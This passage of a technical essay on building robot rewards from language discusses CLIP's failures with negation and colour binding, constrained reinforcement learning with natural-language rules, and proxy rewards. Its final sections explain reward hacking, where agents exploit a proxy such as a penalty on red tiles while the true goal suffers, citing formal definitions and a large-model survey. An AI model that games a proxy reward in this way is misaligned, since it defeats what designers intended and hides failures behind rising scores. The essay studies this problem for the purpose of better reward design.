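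In another experiment, the researchers removed the collision penalty and no longer ended an episode when the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, to test whether the descriptions were enough on their own. Over all of training, cars with changing descriptions had an average of 476 such collisions, compared with 608 for cars with the fixed pair and 556 for cars with a hand-written reward for smooth driving. The fixed pair did best at avoiding other vehicles, with collisions in 17% of episodes against 23% for the changing descriptions. This makes sense, since its unwanted sentence is about two cars. The changing descriptions helped to protect people, but cars using them still hit at least one pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist in 27% of the last 100 episodes.

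The cars also did badly in four towns they had not trained in. Cars trained with changing descriptions completed 5.8% of routes, compared with 14.3% for cars trained with the hand-written reward, though they collided at the lowest speeds in every town. In both sets of experiments, the policy used an overhead map drawn from the simulator's labels to steer, so we can't tell how well a policy with only a camera would do.

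### Putting "not" in the sentence

A designer could instead include the ban in the description of the goal and reward the robot for matching "a robot on a floor that is not red". This works badly with CLIP, which often scores images as if the "not" were missing.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples in 18 variations, covering photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, a model has to find images that fit a query such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it has to pick the right caption from four. The wrong captions describe an absent object as present or a present object as absent.

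Most CLIP-type models did little better on the second task, choosing a caption, than the 25% expected from guessing. On one collection of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption described what the image included, but only 3% when it described what the image did not include, which is far worse than guessing. Models tended to choose captions stating that a visible object was absent, apparently because those captions named the object. Larger models of the same type, with up to 632 million parameters, were no better. Extra training on millions of captions with negation raised recall in the search task by 10% and accuracy on the caption task by at least 28%.

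On the tiles, a model that ignored "not" would reverse the reward. "A floor that is not red" would score higher on red tiles than on grey ones, and a robot rewarded for matching it would seek out the red floor. Alhamoud and colleagues did not train agents, so this is an inference from how the models match captions. The sentence describing the wanted outcome in the driving experiments has the same weakness because it includes "no car accidents". A picture of an accident could raise its score and cancel part of the penalty from the collision sentence. "An empty road" would be safer wording.

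Question-answering models handle negation better, but still make many mistakes. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn existing questions about images into 7,379 negated ones with two possible answers, for example changing "Who wrote this book?" to "Who did not write this book?". The best of the 20 models tested, Qwen2-VL-72B, answered 92.2% of the original questions correctly and 72.7% of the negated ones. Across all 20 models, accuracy dropped by an average of 29.7 points. People answered 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions correctly, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

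In some model families, accuracy on negated questions fell as models grew, then recovered. The researchers' explanation is that a model that ignores "not" answers wrongly whenever it understands the picture, so better vision lowers its accuracy until it also learns to handle negation. Training data may be part of the cause, since only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

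Two methods from late 2026 improve the results without retraining the vision-language model. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, use a small text model to separate what a caption affirms from what it denies. For "a kitchen with no toaster", CLIP scores the image against "a kitchen", and the program then lowers the result if the image also matches "a toaster". For a caption that only denies something, such as "no toaster", one version of the method uses

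$$R = 2c - e$$

where $e$ is the evidence that a toaster is present and $c$ is a reference value between typical scores for "present" and "absent". With the same CLIP model, the full method raised accuracy on NegBench's two sets of photograph questions from 24.8% to 82.4% and from 27.6% to 93.0%. These results came from a version that also compares the objects mentioned in the four captions, which an agent's reward would not normally have available.

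The formula changes the sign of $e$ and adds a constant. This works for ranking captions, but as a reward it again lets the agent earn reward by standing still. If $c$ is 0.25, an agent facing a grey tile with $e$ = 0.22 earns 0.28 at every step. The method also mainly deals with whether an object is present, but in "a floor that is not red", the floor is present and only its colour is negated.

Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, work on question-answering models. Their program reduces a question to its pattern, such as "Which X is not Y?", and has the model write one sentence of advice for questions of that type. It then puts the pattern and the advice in front of the question. They tested this on NegVQA and on 1,000 new questions that express negation without "not", "no" or "without". The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

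| Model | NegVQA, plain | NegVQA, with advice | Implicit negation, plain | Implicit negation, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2 | 76.3 | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 70.6 | 75.5 | 50.5 | 67.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1 | 79.1 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 51.0 | 54.4 | 46.7 | 56.9 |

Even with advice, these models get at least a fifth of the NegVQA questions wrong, while guessing would get half wrong. This matters for rewards because the models are small enough to score many images during training. The researchers did not test the leading models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes.

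Cai and colleagues also told the model to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. This fixed rule lowered Qwen3VL-2B's score from 51.0% to 29.8%. The rule is logically sound when there are two options, and ordinary code can apply it without error. A program can give the vision-language model the question "Is the tile under the robot red?" and then change the sign of the answer, so the model never has to process a negation.

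### Setting a limit on red tiles

Instead of subtracting from the reward, a program can keep a separate count of unwanted events, called the *cost*, and require the agent to stay within a limit. The agent then has to solve a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le h$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R$ is its expected total reward, $J_C$ is its expected total cost and $h$ is the limit. If each red tile has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0, the robot takes the detour, even if shelves make it ten steps long.

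The limit applies to the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed it. With a limit of 1, a robot that takes the straight route on half its runs and the detour on the rest stays within the limit because it crosses one red tile on average. If each step earns −1, its average reward is −5, better than the −6 from always taking the detour.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to turn a sentence about what to avoid into a cost, using a set of environments they call HazardWorld. In the grid version, an agent on a 13-by-13 map collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, among patches of lava, water and grass. It can see only the 7-by-7 area around it. A sentence describes the terrain it must avoid, and each violation incurs a cost of 1.

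Online workers wrote 984 such sentences, of three kinds. Some set a budget, for example by allowing up to five steps on lava. Others set a distance, such as "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them". The rest set rules that depend on what the agent has already done, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass".

The network, called the constraint interpreter, takes the sentence and the visible part of the map as input. It outputs a number for the limit and a *mask*, which marks each cell as forbidden or not. For sentences that depend on the past, it also keeps a memory of where the agent has been. In the first stage of training, an agent moves at random and the interpreter learns from the true costs of what happens. In the second, the researchers fix the interpreter and train the policy on the costs it predicts. Each update first changes the policy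 to earn more reward, then moves it back towards policies that stay within the limit.

The researchers tested the agent on new maps with 197 sentences it had not trained on. They also changed the value of the key from 3 to −3, so the agent had to learn a new task while obeying the sentence, without any signal showing when it had actually violated it. Across the grid and a simulated robot task, their method earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations. A network that received the same sentences but produced no separate mask usually broke more constraints and earned less. Because the mask is separate, the program can combine several bans by adding their masks, without retraining the policy.

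This is close to what a robot would need to obey "stay off the red floor", except that HazardWorld's agents do not have to recognise lava in a camera image. Yang and colleagues leave more realistic visuals to later work.

### Predicting costs without examples of violations

The interpreter needs true costs to learn from, so someone still has to program what counts as a violation. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoid this by comparing two texts. GPT-3.5 shortens the person's sentence to its essential ban, and a program describes the agent's situation using templates. A sentence encoder turns both texts into embeddings, and the predicted cost is

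$$\hat{c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_{\text{ban}}, h_{\text{situation}}) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 in a robot task. The researchers first fine-tune the encoder so that bans on the same thing have similar embeddings and bans on different things do not.

The encoder's insensitivity to "not" may help here. "Do not step on lava" needs to be similar to "the agent is on lava" for the violation to be detected, and it will be if "lava" affects the encoding more than "do not" does. Obeying an instruction such as "stay on the grass", however, would make the two texts similar and so count as a violation. The experiments used sentences about what to avoid, so they do not test this case.

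In the grid, the fine-tuned encoder detected 98.0% of violations, up from 86.6% before fine-tuning, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. For every 100 real violations, it missed 2 and raised about 11 false alarms.

To train the policy, Lou and colleagues maximise $J_R - \alpha J_C$, where $\alpha$ is a penalty that changes during training:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \alpha + \eta\,(J_C - h)\big)$$

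The penalty $\alpha$ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a rate set by the step size $\eta$. In the tile example, suppose each step earns −1, the limit is 0, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ starts at 0. The robot crosses two red tiles, so each update adds 0.2 to the penalty. After five updates the penalty is 1 and the two routes earn the same total. After the sixth, the robot takes the detour. With the shelves in place, the penalty has to pass 3, which takes 16 updates. The program finds a large enough penalty on each floor without anyone calculating it.

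A false alarm raises the penalty just as a real violation does. With a limit of 0, the penalty keeps rising as long as any alarms remain, so the robot can give up almost any amount of reward to avoid a harmless tile. Lou and colleagues saw signs of over-caution in some tasks, where their agents broke fewer constraints than agents trained on true costs. They attribute this to the model treating risky but permitted actions as violations.

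Over-caution is a bigger problem where there is little room to move. In a layout called *longpath*, lava covers everything except one winding path. Agents trained with the full method stepped on forbidden terrain 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 times for agents trained without GPT-3.5's shortened sentences. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule produced worse policies than comparing embeddings, though both models are now old.

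Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, extended the method to groups of agents and found that similarity alone did not capture the constraints well enough. They therefore also asked a language model whether the agent had broken the rule, and multiplied the similarity by 1 for yes or 0 for no. A permitted situation that resembles a forbidden one is then not penalized unless the language model also mistakes it for a violation.

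Both methods avoid programming a separate cost for each sentence, but they rely on an accurate description of the situation. In Lou and colleagues' experiments, the templates supplied that description. A robot with a camera would need a model to generate it from images, for example by describing the tile as red, and an error would carry over into the cost.

### Penalty or limit

A person setting a penalty has to decide how many extra steps one red tile is worth, while a person setting a limit decides how many red tiles are acceptable and lets training work out the penalty. A limit is easier to state in ordinary words, and "never" or "at most five times" means the same on every floor. On any single floor, the two can produce the same route. With the original tiles, for example, a limit of 0 has the same effect as any penalty above 1 per red tile.

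The choice between a penalty and a limit matters more when every route to the goal crosses the feature. Suppose a red strip one tile wide spans the floor, and the four-step route to the goal crosses one red tile. Each step earns −1, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. With a penalty of 3 per red tile, crossing earns −7 and standing still earns −100, so the robot crosses. With a limit of 0 red tiles, it stays where it is. Stopping is right if the red marks an open shaft but probably wrong if it marks a damp patch, and "stay off the red floor" could refer to either. If the robot starts on a red tile and that tile counts, no policy can meet the limit, and $\alpha$ rises throughout training.

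A very large penalty can have the same effect as a limit of 0. With a penalty of 200 per red tile, crossing earns −204 and the robot again stands still. Yang and colleagues warn that large penalties can make training unstable or stop the agent from moving. Even a small penalty can stop an agent from moving if it gets no reward for progress. In the 2024 driving experiments, one hand-written reward gave −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and the car travelled an average of 21 centimetres per episode.

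Neither approach prevents violations during learning. An agent with a fixed penalty has to cross some red tiles before it learns that they are penalized, and one with an adjustable penalty keeps crossing them until the penalty is high enough. Yang and colleagues' method limits violations from the start of policy training, but its interpreter first needs examples from a random agent that walks through lava. These violations do no harm in a simulator. A real robot could avoid them if a route planner marked the red area as off-limits on an accurate map before the robot moved.

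## When the model misreads colour

A score for "a robot on a red floor" is useful only if it rises when the floor is red, and not when something else is. This requires *attribute binding*, which means linking a property such as colour to the object that has it. A model can correctly detect red, grey, a floor and a wall and still fail at binding, because "red floor, grey wall" and "grey floor, red wall" contain the same four concepts. If the two scenes score alike, a penalty for red floor applies equally to a robot on a grey floor beside a red wall.

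### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 pictures, each showing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. For each picture, they took a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [mask]" and filled the blank with red, yellow, purple, green and orange in turn. They counted the colour in the sentence CLIP matched most closely to the picture as its answer.

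With one object in the picture, CLIP named its colour correctly 92.9% of the time. With two, it gave the right colour 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so CLIP detected the colours but attached them to the wrong objects. Moving the objects around, changing their sizes or using a larger image encoder made little difference.

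The researchers call this *concept association bias* and attribute it to CLIP matching the sentence and the picture as loose collections of concepts. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so "yellow lemon" covers only the lemon in a picture that also shows an eggplant. "Purple lemon" covers more of the picture because purple is closely associated with eggplants.

To test this, they generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. The bias mostly disappeared, but CLIP still couldn't bind colours to objects. It chose the named object's colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time, which is close to random guessing between the two.

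The bias was weaker in models that process the words and the picture together, and weakest in OFA, which learned only by generating text:

| Model | One object: right colour | Two objects: right colour | Two objects: the other object's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.9% | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| BLIP (image-text matching) | 92.5% | 12.3% | 84.1% |
| BLIP-2 with a language model | 98.4% | 60.4% | 37.7% |
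| OFA | 87.9% | 85.5% | 7.8% |

CLIP has the same trouble with ordinary photographs. The researchers examined 100 of its wrong answers to colour questions from a standard collection and judged that about half came from this bias. In one case, CLIP called a banana black in a picture that also included black-and-white portraits.

Floors come in many colours, so a red floor is probably more like the red lemon than the yellow one, and CLIP would often confuse the floor's colour with the wall's. A fire extinguisher could cause more confusion because it is so strongly associated with red. CLIP might give a grey floor with an extinguisher on the wall a high score for "a robot on a red floor", and a robot penalised for being on red floor would then learn to avoid extinguishers. Yamada and colleagues didn't test floors or train agents, so these predictions are extrapolated from their results on fruit.

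The researchers tried to fix the colour errors by adding a layer that combines CLIP's two embeddings and training it on questions about photographs. The share of right answers rose from 1.1% to 35.2% for fruit in natural colours. For fruit in unusual colours it fell from 43.6% to 21.6%, and most answers named a colour that was not in the picture. The extra training had apparently taught the model what colour things usually are, which is little help in identifying a floor that is unexpectedly red.

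### Where the binding gets lost

CLIP could fail at binding because its embeddings don't contain information about which object has which colour, or because the comparison between the embeddings doesn't use that information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh found that the comparison is the main cause in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025).

The researchers used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. For each kind of object, they trained a *linear probe* to predict its colour from an embedding. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. The probe for cubes received only the embedding of the whole picture, and was tested on combinations of colour and object that it had not trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. It was right 96% of the time, compared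 with 12% for guessing. Probes on the sentence embeddings were right 100% of the time. Yet when CLIP had to choose between the true caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right little more than half the time.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose each embedding has three numbers. The first encodes that red, grey, a floor and a wall are all present. The second encodes whether the floor or the wall is red, but only for pictures, and the third does the same only for sentences.

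| | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Picture of a red floor and grey wall | (2, 1, 0) |
| Picture of a grey floor and red wall | (2, −1, 0) |
| "Red floor, grey wall" | (2, 0, 1) |
| "Grey floor, red wall" | (2, 0, −1) |

Each embedding alone shows what is red. But the cosine between either picture and either sentence is 4/5, or 0.8, because the numbers that differ are always multiplied by zero. If a program swaps the second and third numbers in the sentence embeddings, each picture scores 5/5 = 1.0 with its own sentence and 3/5 = 0.6 with the other.

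Koishigarina and colleagues' repair, LABCLIP, learns a change of this sort. It multiplies the sentence embedding $u$ by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with the picture embedding $v$:

$$\text{score} = v \cdot (A\,u)$$

$A$ starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Training then raises the scores of true captions and lowers those of other captions, including copies with the colours swapped. CLIP's own parameters stay fixed. These are the results on new pictures from three collections, two of which show animals with various colours and textures:

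| Scenes | True or swapped caption: CLIP | True or swapped caption: LABCLIP | Probe on the picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 58% | 95% | 96% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 97% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions mixed) | 50% | 94% | 95% |

The gains on photographs were smaller. On a test of swapped words, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, about the same as the 75% from retraining all of CLIP. LABCLIP was slightly worse than CLIP at recognising single objects.

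This is encouraging for anyone whose reward depends on CLIP. A simulator can produce any number of pictures of red floors with grey walls and grey floors with red walls, and swapping the words in their captions takes one line of code. The evidence is thinner for cluttered rooms, because the probes' accuracy on pictures fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Koishigarina and colleagues also measured only which caption scored higher, not by how much. To work as a reward, the repaired score would still need to differ between red and grey floors by more than the penalty for extra steps, and nobody has reported training an agent on it.

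### CLIP on a grid world

The robot-on-tiles example resembles MiniGrid, whose simple drawings look nothing like photographs. In *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Karkus and colleagues (2022) checked what CLIP could detect in one MiniGrid picture by giving it pairs of long captions that differed in one detail. The last column of the table below gives the difference in cosine similarity that would produce the listed probabilities at a temperature of 0.01.

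| What differed | Preferred caption | Other caption | Implied difference in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue squares" or "green squares" | 79.3% | 19.7% | 0.014 |
| "Top left yellow key" or "yellow key" | 56.7% | 42.8% | 0.003 |
| "Two" or "three" blue squares | 62.1% | 37.7% | 0.005 |
| A circle and a dash in the yellow squares, or two circles | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.019 |

CLIP preferred the caption the researchers intended every time, and they conclude that it can distinguish colours, counts and positions even in a grid world. The test gives only limited support for using CLIP as a reward. The picture had no green squares, so a model that only detects which colours are present would pass the first row. Testing whether CLIP matches colours to the right objects would require swapping two colours that were both in the picture. In the second row, both captions are true and one adds a detail,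 so the result doesn't show that CLIP would reject "bottom right". The implied differences are also tiny compared with a penalty of 1 per step.

Gupta and colleagues encouraged exploration by rewarding agents for reaching states whose picture embedding differed from the previous one. They didn't use the captions for any training. In a task where the agent has to find a hidden key, these agents reached an average return of 0.90, while agents trained with an earlier exploration method got 0. Like the linear probes, this result suggests that CLIP's picture embeddings hold more useful detail than comparing them with sentences reveals.

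Gupta and colleagues note that CLIP's training data included few grid worlds, if any. Someone describing a MiniGrid picture without knowing the game would call the agent a triangle and the door a square, so the words in a reward for "a robot at a door" don't match the drawing. A flat red square also lacks the tile joints, skirting boards and reflections that help identify a red floor in a photograph. That probably also helps explain why adding realistic textures made the MountainCar agents succeed in 2023.

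One advantage of drawn scenes is that each colour is exact and the same everywhere, whereas in a real building it can be unclear whether a tile is red.

### Where red ends

A camera reading depends on the surface and the light together. For each of the three colour channels, roughly,

$$\text{reading} = \text{share of light the surface reflects} \times \text{strength of the light}$$

Under white light with a strength of 200 in every channel, a brown tile that reflects 75% of the red light, 47.5% of the green and 30% of the blue gives a reading of (150, 95, 60). A grey tile that reflects 50% of the light in every channel gives the same reading under an orange lamp with strengths of 300, 190 and 120. No rule based on these pixels alone can tell the two tiles apart. The program has to use the surroundings, for example by checking whether a white door frame nearby also looks orange.

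The same reading also passes the red test in the earlier overhead-camera script, which required the red number to be more than 1.5 times each of the others. Raising the factor to 2 would exclude both tiles, neither of which is red, but it would also exclude a faded red tile with a reading of (180, 100, 95).

A plain shadow doesn't change the ratios between the three numbers, but colour words also depend on brightness. A tile that most people would call orange in bright light is one they would call brown if it were dark enough. Outdoor shadows also tend to be bluish, because the light in them comes from the sky.

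Colour words have no exact boundaries either. A terracotta tile lies somewhere between red, orange and brown, and two people can reasonably disagree about whether it is red. A vision-language model's boundary blends the ways many people used the word in captions and other training text. But an agent told to "stay off the red floor" should use the speaker's boundary, which may depend on the building. The speaker surely means the terracotta tiles if the only others are grey, but probably doesn't if some are bright red.

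People disagree about pictures fairly often, even when the question isn't about colour. In *HumanVQA* (2026), participants answered questions about images under four sets of viewing conditions. Typically, 75% to 86% of them gave the most common answer, and everyone agreed in only 22% to 45% of cases. A designer can remove much of the guesswork by showing the speaker photographs of the floor, including the doubtful tiles, and asking which tiles to avoid.

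A tile with an intermediate score for red incurs only part of the penalty. On the original floor, with a red weight of −2, a 50% red score for terracotta makes the direct route and the detour equally good, so a slight shift in the light could change which route the robot takes.

### How well current models name colours

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 question-answering models on 11 kinds of colour task, and had people do nine of them as well. These are some of the results:

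| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Say what colour an object is, or whether a colour is present | 82.9% | 92.0% |
| Find the object that has a given colour | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Compare colours | 71.3% | 79.8% |
| Count the objects of a given colour | 50.5% | 81.3% |
| Compare colours in an optical illusion | 50.5% | 63.0% |

The second row comes closest to testing binding. There the best models did almost as well as people, a large improvement on CLIP, which had called lemons purple. The best models did much worse when they had to keep track of many coloured objects at once.

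The illusion scores are harder to interpret. In many illusions, two patches have identical pixels but look different because one seems to be in shadow, and the correct answer is that they match. A floor reward requires the opposite skill, since a red tile in shadow should still count as red even if its pixels match those of a brown tile in the light. A model that is fooled by an illusion in the way people are might therefore be better suited to judging the floor. The benchmark doesn't show whether the models made that kind of error. Most models did better on these questions when the researchers removed the colour from the pictures.

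*ColorBench* also shows that recolouring a picture can change some models' answers to questions that have nothing to do with colour. The researchers took 493 pictures with such questions and made nine recoloured copies of each, changing the colour of the whole picture, the object the question was about or the largest other area. A model passed only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine copies. InternVL2.5-78B passed 86.2% of the time. GPT-4o passed 46.2% of the time, or 69.9% when it reasoned step by step first.

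Those models are now old. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on questions that three people had all answered correctly. On the colour questions, Qwen-3.8-Max scored 69.2%, GPT-6 Astra 65.4%, and the weakest of the eight models 25.6%. These scores don't represent everyday accuracy, because the researchers had removed questions that models already found easy. The scoring was generous, though, because a model got credit if any of its three attempts was right. A reward program usually queries the model once per picture, and GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 22% to 65%.

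*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but the average dropped to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

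The consistency figure matters more for a reward, because the model answers nearly the same question thousands of times during training, about slightly different pictures. Judging whether one clearly visible tile is red is easier than most tasks in these benchmarks, though, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably be right nearly every time. The models cheap enough to score every step of training are smaller and make more mistakes.

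### Crossing colour with object and place

A designer can use a small experiment, but not benchmark scores, to find out whether a particular model, sentence and camera will work on a particular floor. The experiment requires no training. The designer makes pictures in which the colour of the tile, the colours of other objects and the robot's position vary independently, then scores each picture against the sentence.

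Suppose the sentence is "a robot on a red floor". The tile under the robot can be red or grey, the wall can be red or grey, and the robot can be in the top or bottom row, which makes eight combinations. Here are invented scores for a model that binds badly:

| Tile under the robot | Wall | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Grey | 0.220 | 0.226 |
| Grey | Red | 0.252 | 0.258 |
| Red | Grey | 0.246 | 0.252 |
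| Red | Red | 0.262 | 0.268 |

Each factor's effect is the average of the four scores with one setting minus the average of the four with the other. Red tiles average 0.257 and grey tiles 0.239, so the tile changes the score by 0.018. The wall changes it by 0.024 and the row by 0.006, so this "red floor" reward depends more on the wall than on the tile.

The tile's colour can have a large effect on a model's average score even when the model gets some combinations wrong, so the designer should also compare the lowest score on a red tile with the highest on a grey one. Here those scores are 0.246 and 0.258, so no threshold separates red tiles from grey ones.

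The pictures need to include combinations that seldom occur in the building. If the designer had tried only a grey tile with a grey wall and a red tile with a red wall, the score would have risen by 0.042 and the reward would have looked fine. Koishigarina and colleagues found this problem in an existing collection of animal pictures, where the animal on the left was always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right was always red or stone-textured. A probe could have predicted colour from position, so they made a new collection, PUG:SPARE, with the positions mixed.

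Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used a similar comparison to find objects that mislead question-answering models. For example, an umbrella can lead a model to say it is raining on a sunny day. For each suspected cue, the researchers generated ten pictures with it and ten without. They kept the 124 cues that lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly, but 50.0% of those about pictures with a misleading cue. Warning GPT-4o about such cues raised its accuracy on those pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%, so a better prompt is worth trying but won't prevent every error.

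Adding more factors takes little extra work. Lighting, a red bucket and a borderline shade of red would bring the total to six factors and 64 combinations, or 320 pictures with five camera angles each. At the speeds measured for *Reward-Zero*, scoring them takes under two seconds with a small CLIP model and about 11 minutes with a question-answering model. A script can produce all the pictures in a simulator, and in a real building someone can lay coloured sheets on the floor and hang them on the wall.

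If the wall affects the score too much, the simplest remedy is to crop it out. CLIP was right about fruit in natural colours 92.9% of the time when there was only one object, so showing just the tile under the robot avoids most of the binding problem. The program then needs the tile's location, as it did for the pixel test. Otherwise, the designer can switch to a question-answering model or train a matrix like LABCLIP's, and rescore the same pictures.

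The check covers only the factors the designer thought of, and an agent in training will reach views that nobody photographed. The designer can save the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures from each stage of training and have a person label them. This can reveal objects that were missing from the original set, such as a red poster or an orange lamp.

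## When the described feature is only a stand-in for the goal

Even if the model identifies every red tile correctly, the robot can still drive through water, because the penalty on red is a proxy reward and the speaker's real goal is to keep the robot off wet floor.

Take a larger floor with 100 tiles:

| | Wet | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Grey | 1 | 85 | 86 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

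The correlation between red and wet is

$$\frac{9\times 85 - 5\times 1}{\sqrt{14\times 86\times 10\times 90}} \approx 0.73$$

Keeping to grey tiles would cut the time a randomly wandering robot spends on wet tiles from 10% to about 1.2% (1 in 86). But a trained robot repeats whichever route earns the most reward. If the one wet grey tile lies on the shortest route that avoids red tiles, a robot that follows the advice perfectly will drive over it on every trip.

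The next table compares three routes across this floor. Each step subtracts 1 point. The proxy reward subtracts 3 points for each red tile, and the true reward, which the person never wrote down, subtracts 3 for each wet tile.

| Route | Steps | Red tiles | Wet tiles | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 2 | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| Shortest without red | 6 | 0 | 1 | −6 | −9 |
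| Longer, without red | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The robot takes the 6-step route, although the 8-step one is better for the person. It also detours around the five dry red tiles, which are harmless, but this mistake is less serious.

### Why training finds the exceptions

If 100 routes are equally good for the person, and the proxy scores 99 of them correctly but overrates one by 3 points, its average error is only 0.03 points. A robot that maximizes the proxy takes the overrated route every time, while one that picks at random takes it 1% of the time. A proxy's accuracy on ordinary behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how a robot behaves after training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable.

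*Reward hacking* means gaining a high proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted. It differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. It also describes experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses. The proxy keeps rising, so watching it alone would not reveal the problem.

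Their formal definition compares pairs of policies. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under the two rewards. The 6-step and 8-step routes are such a pair.

Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. In this example, rooms can safely be left out as long as their total value is no greater than the value of any single rewarded room.

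That safety disappears once the robot can also act at random. Suppose a proxy and a true reward put three routes in the same order, but with different gaps:

| Route | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 5 | 5 |

The proxy is higher for B than for the coin toss, while the true reward is higher for the coin toss. A similar mixture exists whenever the gaps differ in proportion. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to the set of all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They prove that an unhackable proxy must rank these policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that are close to the best, or to policies that rarely act at random.

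So a penalty on red is hackable, as is nearly any other substitute for a penalty on water. If the set of policies is finite, such as all policies that never act at random, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the water penalty, but a person might not think of it.

The theorem shows only that hacking is possible, not that it will happen. Skalse and colleagues point out that the definition also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to discover. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the robot's reference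 policy is to take the straight route, training on "stay off the red floor" raises the true reward from −10 to −9, so by this definition the penalty on red is a flawed but useful reward.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot could allow for the difference between the stated reward and the designer's true goal by treating the reward as a clue to that goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start by observing that designers choose a reward with particular settings in mind. The robot can therefore infer from the reward what designers want in those settings, but little about what they want in situations they never considered.

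Their model of the designer is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{true reward of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ stands for the stated weights, $w^*$ for the true ones, and $\beta$ for how good the designer is at choosing a reward. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$ from $\tilde w$, much as a pragmatic listener infers what a speaker meant from a sentence.

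Suppose the speaker has only seen a building where every red tile is wet and every grey tile is dry. In that building, a penalty of 3 on red and a penalty of 3 on wet produce identical behaviour. If the robot considered the two penalties equally likely to be the intended one before hearing "red is −3", it should still consider them equally likely afterwards, even though the speaker named only red.

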